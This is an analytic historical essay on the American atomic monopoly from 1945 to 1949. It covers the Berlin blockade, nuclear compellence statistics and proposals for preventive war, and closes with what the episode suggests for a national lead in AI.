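The confrontation over Berlin was the most serious of the monopoly years. The city lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany, so the roads, railways and canals that the Western powers used to reach their sectors crossed Soviet-held territory.

The quarrel was about Germany as a whole. In 1947 the Americans announced the Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe, which required the German economy to recover. In the first half of 1948 the Americans, British and French agreed to create a West German state. On 18 June the American military governor told the Soviets that the western zones would get a new currency. The Soviets stopped road traffic to Berlin the next day and cut the railways and waterways on 24 June.

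The Soviet Union, which did not yet have atomic bombs, made the boldest attempt at compellence of these four years when it blockaded Berlin. Stalin wanted the Western powers to abandon or at least postpone the planned West German state. On 3 August he rejected their offer to discuss the currency if he lifted the blockade, and told their ambassadors that if a German government went ahead there would be "nothing left to discuss". If they would not give way on Germany, he could hope that shortages would drive them out of Berlin.

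As part of its reply, the United States hinted at atomic war by sending B-29s to Britain, although these planes could not carry atomic bombs. Washington announced on 15 July that it would send sixty, and they arrived by the end of the month. The Americans made little effort to use the deployment as pressure.

The bombers do not appear to have affected Soviet behavior. Avey thinks Moscow probably knew the gesture was empty. He adds that Stalin would have learned little even from a real atomic deployment, because Soviet leaders already assumed the United States would use the bomb if war came and would probably not use it otherwise.

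The Western powers kept their sectors of Berlin supplied by air, and the Soviets could have made this much harder. They had fighters and anti-aircraft guns but never seriously interfered with the flights. They could also have jammed the Western radars, which would have disrupted the airlift without killing anyone. Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed traffic on the air routes. The Soviets announced formation flights and gunnery practice in the air corridors, but most of these never took place. They sometimes shone searchlights at pilots, but this never caused a crash. The one collision between a Soviet and a Western aircraft happened in April, before the full blockade began.

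The blockade also had large gaps on the ground. Food, coal and other goods still entered the western sectors from the Soviet zone, legally and on the black market. In October 1948 American intelligence concluded that this trade still met the vast majority of the western sectors' needs. Avey cites the historian William Stivers, who argues that the airlift would have failed if the Soviets had sealed off the city completely. They did not, partly because their own sector needed the trade too and partly because closing every route would have been difficult. But they could have closed many more than they did.

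Stalin gave up in May 1949 and lifted the blockade in return for another meeting of foreign ministers. At that meeting, the Soviets accepted an obligation to keep traffic to Berlin running normally. Before the blockade, the Western powers had struggled to justify their right of access. They now had Soviet recognition of it, and they went ahead with the West German state.

The bomb did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, and there is no evidence that it made him lift it. The airlift is enough to explain why he did. The bomb probably did affect how far he was willing to go during the blockade. He never came close to shooting down transport planes, which could have started a war in which he expected atomic bombs to fall on Soviet cities. Avey concedes that there is no "smoking gun", and that he has little direct evidence of Soviet leaders discussing an atomic response during the crisis.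 Even without the bomb, the United States would have had a far larger economy than the Soviet Union, and Stalin would have had good reasons to avoid war with it.

Another of Avey's arguments supports some role for the bomb. One standard list has sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear country from 1945 to 2010, so lacking the bomb does not stop countries from fighting those that have it. But in nearly all these wars the nuclear side was also much stronger in other ways. A weak country, such as Egypt or Iraq, can fight a nuclear power without threatening that power's existence, so the nuclear power has little reason to use its nuclear weapons. The Red Army, by contrast, could have taken most of Europe, and the Americans planned to respond to that with atomic bombs. Because Soviet strength made an atomic response more likely, Stalin had to keep his disputes with the United States small.

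### How Stalin behaved under threat

In public, Stalin belittled the bomb, telling an interviewer in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "those with weak nerves" and could not decide a war. In private he called it "a powerful thing, pow-er-ful". After Hiroshima he told his scientists that the balance had been broken and that a Soviet bomb would remove "the great danger". After they tested one, he said that if it had come a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union.

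Other Soviet leaders were frightened too. Molotov recalled taking the bombs dropped on Japan as a warning to the Soviet Union. Gromyko remembered the General Staff worrying about what the Americans could do once they had ten or fifteen bombs. Both men may have embellished these recollections over the years, but Soviet military plans from late 1946 and early 1947 already included defending the country against an air attack that might be atomic.

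The contempt was therefore an act, meant to hide Stalin's fear of the bomb. If the Americans had seen that fear, they would have had reason to bring up the bomb at every meeting. Any concession might look like a response to the bomb and encourage Washington to try again. A concession that Stalin could have made with little risk in 1944 was therefore riskier after August 1945, even if the Americans had no intention of threatening him.

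Stalin also tried to make it politically harder for the United States to use the bomb. Avey cites Gordin's account of a publicity campaign that Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's second in command, organized from 1946. The campaign was meant to embarrass the Americans out of exploiting their advantage and to assure countries allied with Moscow that they were safe without a Soviet bomb.

Stalin could be stubborn in negotiations because that carried little risk of war. He was much more careful with troops and aircraft, because a mistake with them could start a war in which the Americans would use the bomb. Holloway concludes that the monopoly made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force and less willing to compromise. This fits all four disputes reasonably well. It also suggests that the monopoly may have hurt the American offer of international control, because Stalin could not easily accept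 it without seeming to yield to the bomb.

### The ultimatum that Washington never sent

The monopoly plausibly worked as a deterrent. While it lasted, the Soviets did not attack Western Europe, fire on the airlift or fight for the Straits. But deterrence is always hard to prove, because nobody can be sure that the other side would have acted without the threat. In this case, few senior Americans thought Stalin was planning a war.

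There is no clear case in which the atomic monopoly compelled the Soviet Union to do what the United States wanted. Byrnes's hints about the bomb won no concessions. Soviet troops withdrew from Iran, but the United States had made no atomic threat there. The Soviets also kept the roads to Berlin closed for nearly a year.

Yet the United States never threatened to use force against Stalin if he kept building a bomb or rejected the Baruch Plan. The closest it came to an atomic threat was indiscreet talk by military officers. In June 1948 the Soviet embassy formally protested about remarks in *Newsweek* by General George Kenney, the head of the Strategic Air Command. According to the protest, his remarks set out a plan for destroying Moscow, Leningrad and other Soviet cities with atomic bombs. They included no demand that Stalin could have met to avoid such an attack.

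An ultimatum, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others favored, would have been a very different test. The record of these years offers some clues about how it would have turned out, but does not show that it would have failed. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) lists six factors that should affect whether a nuclear threat succeeds. The table applies them to a hypothetical American demand, made between 1946 and 1948, that the Soviet Union end its bomb program.

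| Factor | Position in 1946 to 1948 | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic balance | Only the United States had bombs: nine at the end of 1946 and 50 in 1948 | Helps, and more each year |
| American exposure to atomic attack | None | Helps |
| Size of the American interest | Large, since a Soviet bomb would one day endanger American cities | Helps |
| American interest compared with Soviet | Stalin saw a bomb of his own as the only way out of great danger | Probably hurts |
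| Norms against using the bomb | Still weak, though Truman did not want to use it again | Hurts a little |
| Conventional forces | The Americans had no army that could enforce the demand, and the Red Army could overrun Western Europe | Mixed |

American weakness in conventional forces made an atomic threat more believable, because the United States had no other way to enforce its demand, but it also left Western Europe exposed to Soviet retaliation.

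Downes and Glaser also distinguish between threats that a government expects and threats that surprise it. A surprised government has not yet taken the other side's bombs into account, so a large nuclear advantage should help to change its mind. A government that expected the threat has already decided that it can live with the risk, so the balance of weapons no longer predicts what it will do. The outcome then depends on whether the threatening country can show during the crisis that it cares more about the dispute than its opponent had thought.

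Stalin had expected atomic pressure since August 1945 and had started a crash program anyway, so a bare statement of American superiority would not have surprised him. To change his mind, Truman would have needed to convince him that an attack was coming, for example by moving atomic bombs and suitable bombers to Britain. Truman did not do this even during the Berlin blockade. According to Holloway, the United States did not send nuclear weapons abroad again until 1951, during the Korean War.

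Stalin could also have promised to stop and then continued in secret, so an ultimatum would have had to demand inspection too, which he would have found even harder to accept. These are good reasons to doubt that an ultimatum would have worked, but they are inferences about a threat nobody made. Unlike Byrnes's hints, an ultimatum would have had a definite demand, a large American interest behind it and, if Truman meant it, a plan to attack.

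### Nuclear coercion in the statistics

Political scientists have tried to settle the question by comparing many disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, and counted a threat as successful only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Kroenig studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and argued that the side with more of them is more likely to win. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had earlier studied crises involving at least one nuclear state. In a draft of the article they published as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser counted only cases where one side demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon.

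| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 compellent threats, nuclear and non-nuclear | Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and others 32 percent. With a nuclear monopoly over the target, 16 percent succeeded, against 33 percent otherwise |
| Kroenig | 52 pairings of states in 20 crises, all between nuclear states | The side with more weapons won more often |
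| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairings in 36 crises with at least one nuclear state | States with a monopoly were more likely to prevail |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats since 1945 | About 30 percent succeeded |

The gap between nuclear and other states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures is no longer statistically significant once they allow for things such as military strength and the stakes, so the figures do not show that having the bomb makes threats less effective. They give three reasons why the bomb adds so little: it cannot seize what the challenger wants, using it would provoke a huge backlash, and the stakes for the challenger are rarely high enough to justify that backlash. The first reason applies well to international control, which depended on Soviet cooperation, but the third applies less well to stopping a Soviet bomb.

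The conflicting results come partly from the data. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, relies on a general database of international crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of its crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had tried to coerce the other. It also mixes successful threats with successful wars, so Iraq's defeat in 1991 counts as a win for its opponents even though Iraq had ignored the ultimatum.

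Kroenig answered on the blog Duck of Minerva that every dataset has limitations and that scholars have long accepted this one. That is true, but it does not address the Congo example. Downes and Glaser find nuclear threats in only 17 percent of his cases. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* objects more broadly that he treats unique crises as interchangeable data points and leaves out the personalities and accidents that decided them. Kroenig's cases also exclude the monopoly years of 1945 to 1949, because both sides in every case had nuclear weapons.

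Sechser and Fuhrmann have better data on threats, but success rates can mislead. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives an invented example in which a strong state demands 90 percent of what is in dispute, a weak one demands 30 percent, and each succeeds half the time. If a state gets nothing when its demand is refused, the strong state gets 45 percent on average and the weak one 15, a threefold difference that the success rates do not show.

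Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states choose harder disputes and found the reverse. Only 51 percent of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other states. The comparison is useful, but it does not show how much territory each state asked for. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* also argue that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build bombs. Their threats might therefore fail more often because of their situation, not because the bomb is useless.

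*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Having more weapons is associated with winning crises when the two arsenals are similar in size, but it gives no advantage when they are very unequal. A much weaker state will usually concede before a crisis begins, so the weaker states that let a crisis develop are those that care most about the outcome. Stalin fits this description in the dispute over Germany.

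The ten nuclear threats that Downes and Glaser found are the closest comparison to an ultimatum, but ten is a very small sample. Downes and Glaser leave out Berlin in 1948 because they class the American threat there as deterrence. They regard three of the ten as plausible successes. Two were against countries that had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in 1969. The third was against Japan in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and when Japan was already losing the war.

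## Deciding on preventive war

Truman never sent Stalin an ultimatum, and he rejected attacking without one. Between 1945 and 1950, however, the wartime head of the atomic project, an admiral, an Air Force general, the Secretary of the Navy and Bertrand Russell all argued in some form for war before the Soviet Union had a bomb, or before it had many. Their plans were quite different, though later writers have often grouped them together.

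### Prevention, pre-emption and ultimatums

A preventive war begins with an attack on a rival that is not about to attack. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* quotes the American Defense Department's definition, under which the attacker believes that war, "while not imminent, is inevitable", and that delay would be riskier. A pre-emptive attack requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". International lawyers apply a similar test. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, set it out in the 1840s after the British sank an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. He accepted striking first only against a danger that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

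The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs before August 1949, so no Soviet atomic attack could have met that test. Until then, an American attack on the Soviet bomb program would have been preventive, whatever its supporters called it.

An ultimatum gives the rival a way to avoid war, but also a warning it can use to hide uranium, move scientists and prepare its army. If the rival refuses, the leader who issued the ultimatum has to fight without surprise or back down in public.

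### Attacking without warning

Groves sketched the idea of preventive war in a January 1946 memorandum, which the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* reprints. He thought that a truly realistic United States would let only firm allies that it trusted completely make atomic weapons. If any other country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. This was not quite a recommendation, because Groves complained that his country was too idealistic to act this way. By his rule the time to attack had already come, since Stalin had ordered a crash program the previous August. But Groves expected the Soviets to need many years to build a bomb, and he named no date for an attack.

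Admiral Ralph Ofstie was blunter in a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board on 8 April 1948, two months before the Berlin blockade. He strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. Gentile quotes his willingness to "knock[] hell out of Moscow with atomic bombs". Ofstie also hinted at a surprise attack with bacteria if there was evidence that the Soviets meant to use biological weapons, which was closer to pre-emption.

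General Orvil Anderson worked out a justification for such attacks. He was the main author of an official 1947 study of the air war against Japan, which held that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By this reasoning, destroying that force before the enemy could use it was defense, not aggression. The definition is far too broad, because Stalin could have applied it to the American bomber force with at least as much reason. Anderson taught this view for three years as head of the Air War College. In an August 1950 interview he went further and offered, if ordered, to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", according to TIME's *Background For War* (1950).

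The most quoted line comes from the mathematician John von Neumann: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The evidence for it is thin. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* traces the quotation through two later books to a 1957 article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine, published shortly after von Neumann's death. Writers usually date the remark to 1950. It may well be accurate, but it is one journalist's report of something von Neumann said in conversation, and it does not show what he advised the government during the monopoly.

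### The Bikini board

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs among about ninety target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had appointed a board to evaluate the tests, which included Ofstie and was led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The board held its last meeting on 24 June 1947, and the Division of Military Application's *Final Report of the JCS Evaluation Board for Operation CROSSROADS* (1947) shows that officials were reviewing the text of the board's final report by 4 August. Gentile dates the report to December 1947, but that is when the Joint Chiefs considered publishing it.

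The board first concluded that only outlawing war and setting up adequate international control of weapons of mass destruction could remove the danger. Without these measures, it argued, the United States had to reconsider how it defended itself. An aggressor who struck suddenly with many atomic bombs might cripple a much stronger opponent in the first assault, so waiting for the first blow could mean losing the war.

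Compton and his colleagues therefore asked Congress to redefine aggression to include "the readying of atomic weapons against us". The president would have a duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation", by which they meant a first strike, whenever this was necessary to prevent an atomic attack.

The board proposed pre-emption but left the definition of an imminent attack loose. Bombers loading on a runway would clearly count as readying an attack. Congress was to define what else counted and revise the definition from time to time, so a reactor producing plutonium might count too, and a definition that broad would have turned pre-emption into preventive war.

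The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Proposed Release of an Extracted Version of the Final Report* (1947) contains a letter from Compton about a passage that called for overwhelming an enemy "if he prepares an attack". If Truman decided to cut the passage, Compton wanted a substitute that began "if he attacks", which would have called only for ordinary self-defense.

The Joint Chiefs bracketed these passages and called them "basically of a political nature and thus beyond their purview". Gentile reads this as putting a major change of policy before the president, and correctly notes that the chiefs raised no objection. But they were asking Truman whether to publish the passages, so this is weak evidence that they wanted a first strike. Congress never passed the proposed law.

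### Demands backed by war

Russell's position is the best documented and the most disputed. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) examined more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found none that called for an unconditional attack. Russell wanted a world government, or at least international control of atomic energy, and wanted the West to threaten war to get it.

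His confidence that the threat would work declined over time, and his letters were gloomier than his speeches:

- **1 September 1945.** He wrote privately that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, and that this was something he "should not dream of advocating".
- **October 1945.** He proposed a confederation that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it refused after time to reflect, a reason for war "would not be difficult to find".
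- **24 November 1947.** He told Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia.
- **3 December 1947.** In a public speech, he wanted the Western alliance to tell Russia that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way.
- **May 1948.** He wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war".

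Russell's most notorious statement came at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, later a British finance minister, was a pupil there and remembered Russell calling for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In the published record, which is milder, Russell was asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He replied that if Soviet aggression continued, there were three possibilities: war before Russia had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He plainly preferred an early war to a late one, but in the talk itself he had recommended strengthening the Western alliance so that Russia would see it could not win.

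Scholars disagree about whether Russell's proposed ultimatum to the Soviets amounted to advocating preventive war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey thinks an ultimatum is nearly the same as an attack when it demands that a country give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell asked the Soviets to give up only the right to arm and make war, and that he mostly expected them to agree. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* goes further and treats the threat as a strategy for avoiding war. That aim matters more for judging Russell's character than for judging his policy, because a government that adopted the policy would have had to be ready to fight. Russell admitted this in a 1959 interview, saying "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

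Perkins also contrasts Russell with the Pentagon, which he believes advocated surprise attacks on the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1950. He cites the plans Broiler and Trojan, but these set out how to fight a war with atomic bombs. Drafting them does not show that officers wanted to start one.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* names Churchill alongside Russell as a supporter of the logic of preventive war. Churchill's clearest public statement was a speech at Llandudno, in Wales, in October 1948, when he was leader of the opposition. He urged the West to press its demands and force a decision while the Soviets still lacked the bomb. He expected this to make a settlement without bloodshed more likely, and did not say what should happen if the Soviets refused. The claims that he wanted the Americans to bomb Russia come from other people's accounts of private conversations.

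Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, caused the greatest public stir. On 25 August 1950, at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard, he praised the American revolutionaries for becoming "aggressors for freedom" when they started a war with Britain, according to *What Are We Waiting For?* He wanted the United States to declare itself willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". A war to compel cooperation implies a demand, but Matthews did not say what the Soviets would have to do. TIME quoted him as proposing "a war of aggression for peace", which seems to be garbled and makes him sound more like Anderson.

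| Who | Date | Kind of proposal | During the monopoly? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | January 1946 | Preventive attack, as what a realistic country would do | Yes | His own memorandum |
| Bikini board | Mid-1947 | Pre-emptive attack, loosely defined | Yes | Official report |
| Russell | 1945 to 1948 | Ultimatum | Yes | His articles, speeches and letters |
| Ofstie | April 1948 | Preventive attack | Yes | His own memorandum |
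| Churchill | October 1948 | Demands, with no stated penalty | Yes | Public speech. Harsher remarks are second-hand |
| Von Neumann | Usually dated to 1950 | Preventive attack | No | Magazine article after his death |
| Matthews | August 1950 | War to compel cooperation, with no stated terms | No | Public speech |
| Anderson | August 1950 | Preventive attack | No | Press interview |

The American officials who spoke publicly about preventive war did so only after the monopoly had ended. While it lasted, Groves and Ofstie put their views in classified memorandums. Preventive war became a popular idea when Americans realized that the Soviets might bomb them, and by then the best opportunity for it had passed.

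### The argument for fighting early

The case for a preventive war fails if any of four claims is badly wrong: the rival will get the bomb, it will then be far more dangerous, the leading state can still stop it, and fighting now will do less harm than waiting.

Few officials other than Truman doubted that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb. International control might have prevented this, but few still expected an agreement after 1946.

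There were good reasons to think a Soviet bomb would make the United States much less safe. A policy paper in the State Department records observed that atomic weapons work best against highly developed countries with centralized industries, such as the United States. TIME argued that a permanent American lead in numbers would not help much, since 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000.

But a more dangerous rival will not necessarily attack. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because they believed on ideological grounds that capitalism would collapse anyway. He recommended patient containment, meaning firm resistance wherever the Soviets tried to expand, and warned against threats that they could not yield to without losing face. If Kennan was right, the United States could coexist with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. Supporters of preventive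 war had to believe that a later war was likely, and they had little evidence for this beyond the comparison with Hitler.

The weakest claim was that the United States could stop the Soviet program. During the monopoly, American planners did not know where most of the Soviet atomic sites were. Anderson's five nests would have been a poor target even in 1950. TIME took him to mean the bomb factories, and pointed out that he could not hope to destroy bombs the Soviets had already made and hidden. Its guess of 10 to 60 bombs was too high, but even a few could have hit London. The scientists and engineers would also have been hard to kill, and by then they knew how to build new factories.

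The advocates compared a war in which only the Soviet Union would suffer atomic attack with a later one in which American cities would be hit too. This comparison is powerful if the later war is certain, but it leaves out Western Europe, which the Red Army would probably have overrun. TIME judged that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviets than every target in Russia that American bombers could destroy.

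### The calculation

A simple model shows how the four claims fit together. Let *q* be the chance that the rival gets the bomb if the leader does nothing, and *L* the loss the leader then expects. Let *p* be the chance that a war now would prevent this, and *C* the cost of that war. Fighting makes sense only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

The left side is the expected loss a preventive war would avert. Suppose a later atomic war would mean a loss of 100 for the leader and has a 30 percent chance of happening once the rival is armed. Suppose also that living beside an armed rival adds a loss of 10 through concessions and military spending. Then *L* is 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40. An optimistic advocate might assume that the rival is certain to get the bomb, that a preventive war has a 90 percent chance of stopping it, and that this war would mean a loss of 25. The numbers are invented, and each of the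 other rows changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumptions | Expected loss averted | Cost of war now | Fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's | 0.9 × 1 × 40 = 36 | 25 | Yes |
| International control has an even chance of working | 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18 | 25 | No |
| A later war is only 10 percent likely | 0.9 × 1 × 20 = 18 | 25 | No |
| The war has only an even chance of stopping the program | 0.5 × 1 × 40 = 20 | 25 | No |
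| The Red Army takes Western Europe | 36 | 40 | No |
| A later war is 10 percent likely but costs 500 | 0.9 × 1 × 60 = 54 | 25 | Yes |

An advocate can still defend preventive war, as in the last row, by assuming a later war so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies fighting now. The hydrogen bomb made that assumption more plausible in the 1950s. But this reasoning depends heavily on a probability that nobody could measure, and it would justify attacking almost any country that might one day become dangerous.

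The model can also compare a surprise attack with an ultimatum. On the advocate's numbers, a surprise attack is worth 36 − 25 = 11. Suppose that an ultimatum would avert the same loss without a war if Stalin accepted it, but that the warning would cut the chance of stopping his program by force to 70 percent. A war after a refusal would then be worth 28 − 25 = 3, and the ultimatum would be the better choice if the chance of Stalin accepting it were more than about one in four. If the warning cut the chance of success by force to 60 percent, a war would be worth 24 − 25 = −1. The leader would no longer want to carry out the threat, and Stalin might realize this.

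Waiting can also look better than either. Suppose another year of bomb production would reduce the cost of the war from 25 to 20, raising the value of attacking from 11 to 16, but the opportunity disappears if the Soviets test a bomb first. Waiting is then better unless the chance of a test within the year is above 31 percent. The CIA's forecasts made that chance look very small right up to the Soviet test, so even a president who favored preventive war could have kept waiting until it was too late.

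### Uncertainty about the rival's program

The calculation so far assumes that the leader knows the rival is arming. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed that the result changes when the leader is unsure. When the leader can see every step of the rival's program, there is no war. If the leader would gain by attacking, the rival expects an attack and does not start the program. If the leader would not gain, the rival arms and the leader tolerates it.

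War becomes possible when the rival can hope to arm unnoticed and the leader has to act on suspicion. On the advocate's numbers, war causes a loss of 25 and averts a loss of 36 if the rival is arming, but averts nothing if it is not. The leader should therefore attack only if it is more than about 69 percent (25 ÷ 36) sure that the rival is arming. A leader who follows this rule will sometimes attack a country that has no weapons program and sometimes fail to attack one that does.

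American officials had little doubt that the Soviets were working on a bomb, but they were unsure how far the work had gone and where it was taking place. This uncertainty made an attack look less urgent and less likely to succeed. Stalin continued the program, and the United States did not attack. In the terms of Debs and Monteiro, this looks like a case in which the leading state would not have gained by fighting, mainly because the Red Army would have inflicted such heavy losses.

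### Why Washington refused

The *Harmon Report* (1949) concluded that bombing alone was unlikely to force a Soviet surrender. To keep the Soviet Union from restarting its atomic program, the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or force its government to admit inspectors for decades. The United States did not have enough troops for an occupation and did not want to undertake one.

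The allies were another obstacle. American bombers needed British airfields, so the United States could hardly have attacked without British consent. Britain and its neighbors would have suffered most from Soviet retaliation, including invasion, so their governments were unlikely to agree to a war meant to make the United States safer ten years later.

The fullest official answer to the advocates of preventive war was *NSC 68*, a National Security Council paper written between February and April 1950, just after the monopoly ended. Paul Nitze, who directed policy planning at the State Department, led the team that wrote it. The team considered continuing as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, and going to war, but chose a rapid buildup of American and allied strength instead. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Truman approved the paper only after the Korean War had begun that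 June.

NSC 68, written by Paul Nitze's team, took the case for war seriously. Supporters of war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its army only because doing so suited it. Some added that democracies would never mobilize properly except in a war. The paper called this second argument "a powerful argument in the light of history", and events soon supported it. Truman tripled the defense budget only after North Korea attacked the South. However, a limited war started by the other side was enough to bring about that increase.

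The team had two main objections to preventive war. An atomic attack would be a heavy blow but probably would not make the Kremlin give in. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would wreck Western Europe, which the Americans were trying to protect.

NSC 68 also argued that a surprise attack would do lasting moral and political harm. Americans would probably support the war once it began, but responsibility for starting it would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that their government had honestly tried to reach a settlement, and such doubts would be more common abroad, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation. Victory would therefore leave the United States poorly placed to build a stable peace. The argument was partly practical, since the United States would need other countries to accept its leadership after the war.

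NSC 68 allowed an American first strike only if it demonstrably countered a blow "which is on its way or about to be delivered". It called for American forces to be alert enough to strike before the Soviet blow landed, if possible. The paper accepted much of what the Bikini board had asked for in 1947, but set a stricter standard for judging an attack imminent.

The team also ruled out an ultimatum, writing that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviets into acceptable agreements. They treated this as a fact about the country and gave no separate argument for it. The reasons against war would mostly apply, since if Stalin had refused an ultimatum, the United States would have had to fight the same war or make a humiliating retreat.

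On 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech, Truman gave an address mainly about Korea in which he also told the country that Americans did not believe in preventive war (Truman Library, 1950). The Wanganui Chronicle's *No War Unless Russia Wills* (1950) quoted him as calling such a war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". At about the same time, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, relieved Anderson of his post. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, but he kept his post.

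In his memoirs, Truman wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns that the memoirs read the later idea of deterrence back into years when the armed forces were planning mainly to win a war. This is a fair warning about military planning, but it gives little reason to doubt that Truman disliked the idea of starting a war. He expressed the same view in his 1950 speech, and in 1948 he had refused even to let the military hold the bombs.

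### How seriously people took the idea

Historians agree that preventive war never became American policy, but they differ on how much support it had. Brodie remembered it as a "live issue" before 1950, though only among "a very small but earnest minority". Gentile finds more sympathy for it among officers. The idea followed from their belief that bombers would decide the next war and that nobody could stop them once they took off. Its supporters are hard to count because, as he notes, they often spoke cryptically, since most Americans thought their country should never strike first.

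The historian Marc Trachtenberg found preventive-war thinking surprisingly widespread, but concentrated on the period from 1949 to 1954. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the question from 1945 to 1955, and more than half of that decade lies after the first Soviet test. *Preempt or Prevent*, a radio commentary by Gilbert based on work by the historian Richard Rhodes, describes a committee under the retired general James Doolittle that was still recommending an ultimatum in 1953. Evidence from these later years shows that senior people could take the idea seriously, but not that Truman came close to acting on it before August 1949.

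*Historical Trends on Preemption* says the American aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason for restraint. This is hard to test in the monopoly years, because the military case was so weak that a president without scruples might also have refused. The early 1950s are a better test. The United States then had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union only a few, and Truman still rejected a preventive war. But Western Europe was still exposed to the Red Army, so even then he did not have to choose between his principles and a war he could expect to win without heavy losses.

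## Applying the case to a lead in AI

Russell's and von Neumann's proposals reappear in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what could happen if somebody built an AI far more capable than any human. Many other writers on AI have since used the early atomic years as a precedent. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. The advice in these works varies widely, and the United States tried some of it between 1945 and 1949.

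### What writers on AI conclude from the episode

Bostrom asks whether a leader with an overwhelming advantage would use it to set up a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He thinks the United States may have had this chance after 1945. It could have built a large arsenal and destroyed any rival program, or traded its first bombs for a strong United Nations without a veto. The Baruch Plan was a weak version of the second option. Bostrom warns against assuming that a future leader would hold back as the United States did, because governments are cautious and hard to coordinate, while a powerful AI pursuing its own goals might not have these limits.

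That warning is reasonable, but the monopoly is poor evidence for or against it. The Americans had few bombs and could not find most of the Soviet plants. They held back out of weakness as well as caution, so nobody knows what they would have done with a decisive advantage.

Zaidi and Dafoe focus more on how governments make such decisions. They conclude that schemes that normally look naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough, that realists may support them, and that this support can vanish quickly. They also list problems that negotiating itself can cause. In December 1945, for example, Byrnes offended Britain and especially France by dealing directly with Moscow. An American government bargaining with China over AI would probably have similar trouble with its allies.

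Two essays from 2024 recommend offering rivals terms from a position of strength. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should first get so far ahead that China knows it cannot win. He thought it should then offer not to interfere in China's affairs, and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority while sharing its benefits with more and more countries, until the coalition's adversaries would do better to join than to compete. Both essays compare the sharing to Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's program of nuclear assistance.

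Eisenhower announced that program in 1953, four years after the monopoly ended. During the monopoly, the United States came closer to what Aschenbrenner and Amodei recommend, and it failed. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and most of the UNAEC supported Baruch's plan, but Stalin rejected it because he had very little to lose by doing so.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei could correctly answer that the American lead in 1946 was too weak to make Soviet refusal hopeless. But a leader who waits for an overwhelming advantage has to gain it before the rival catches up, and the American arsenal became formidable only in the last year of the monopoly.

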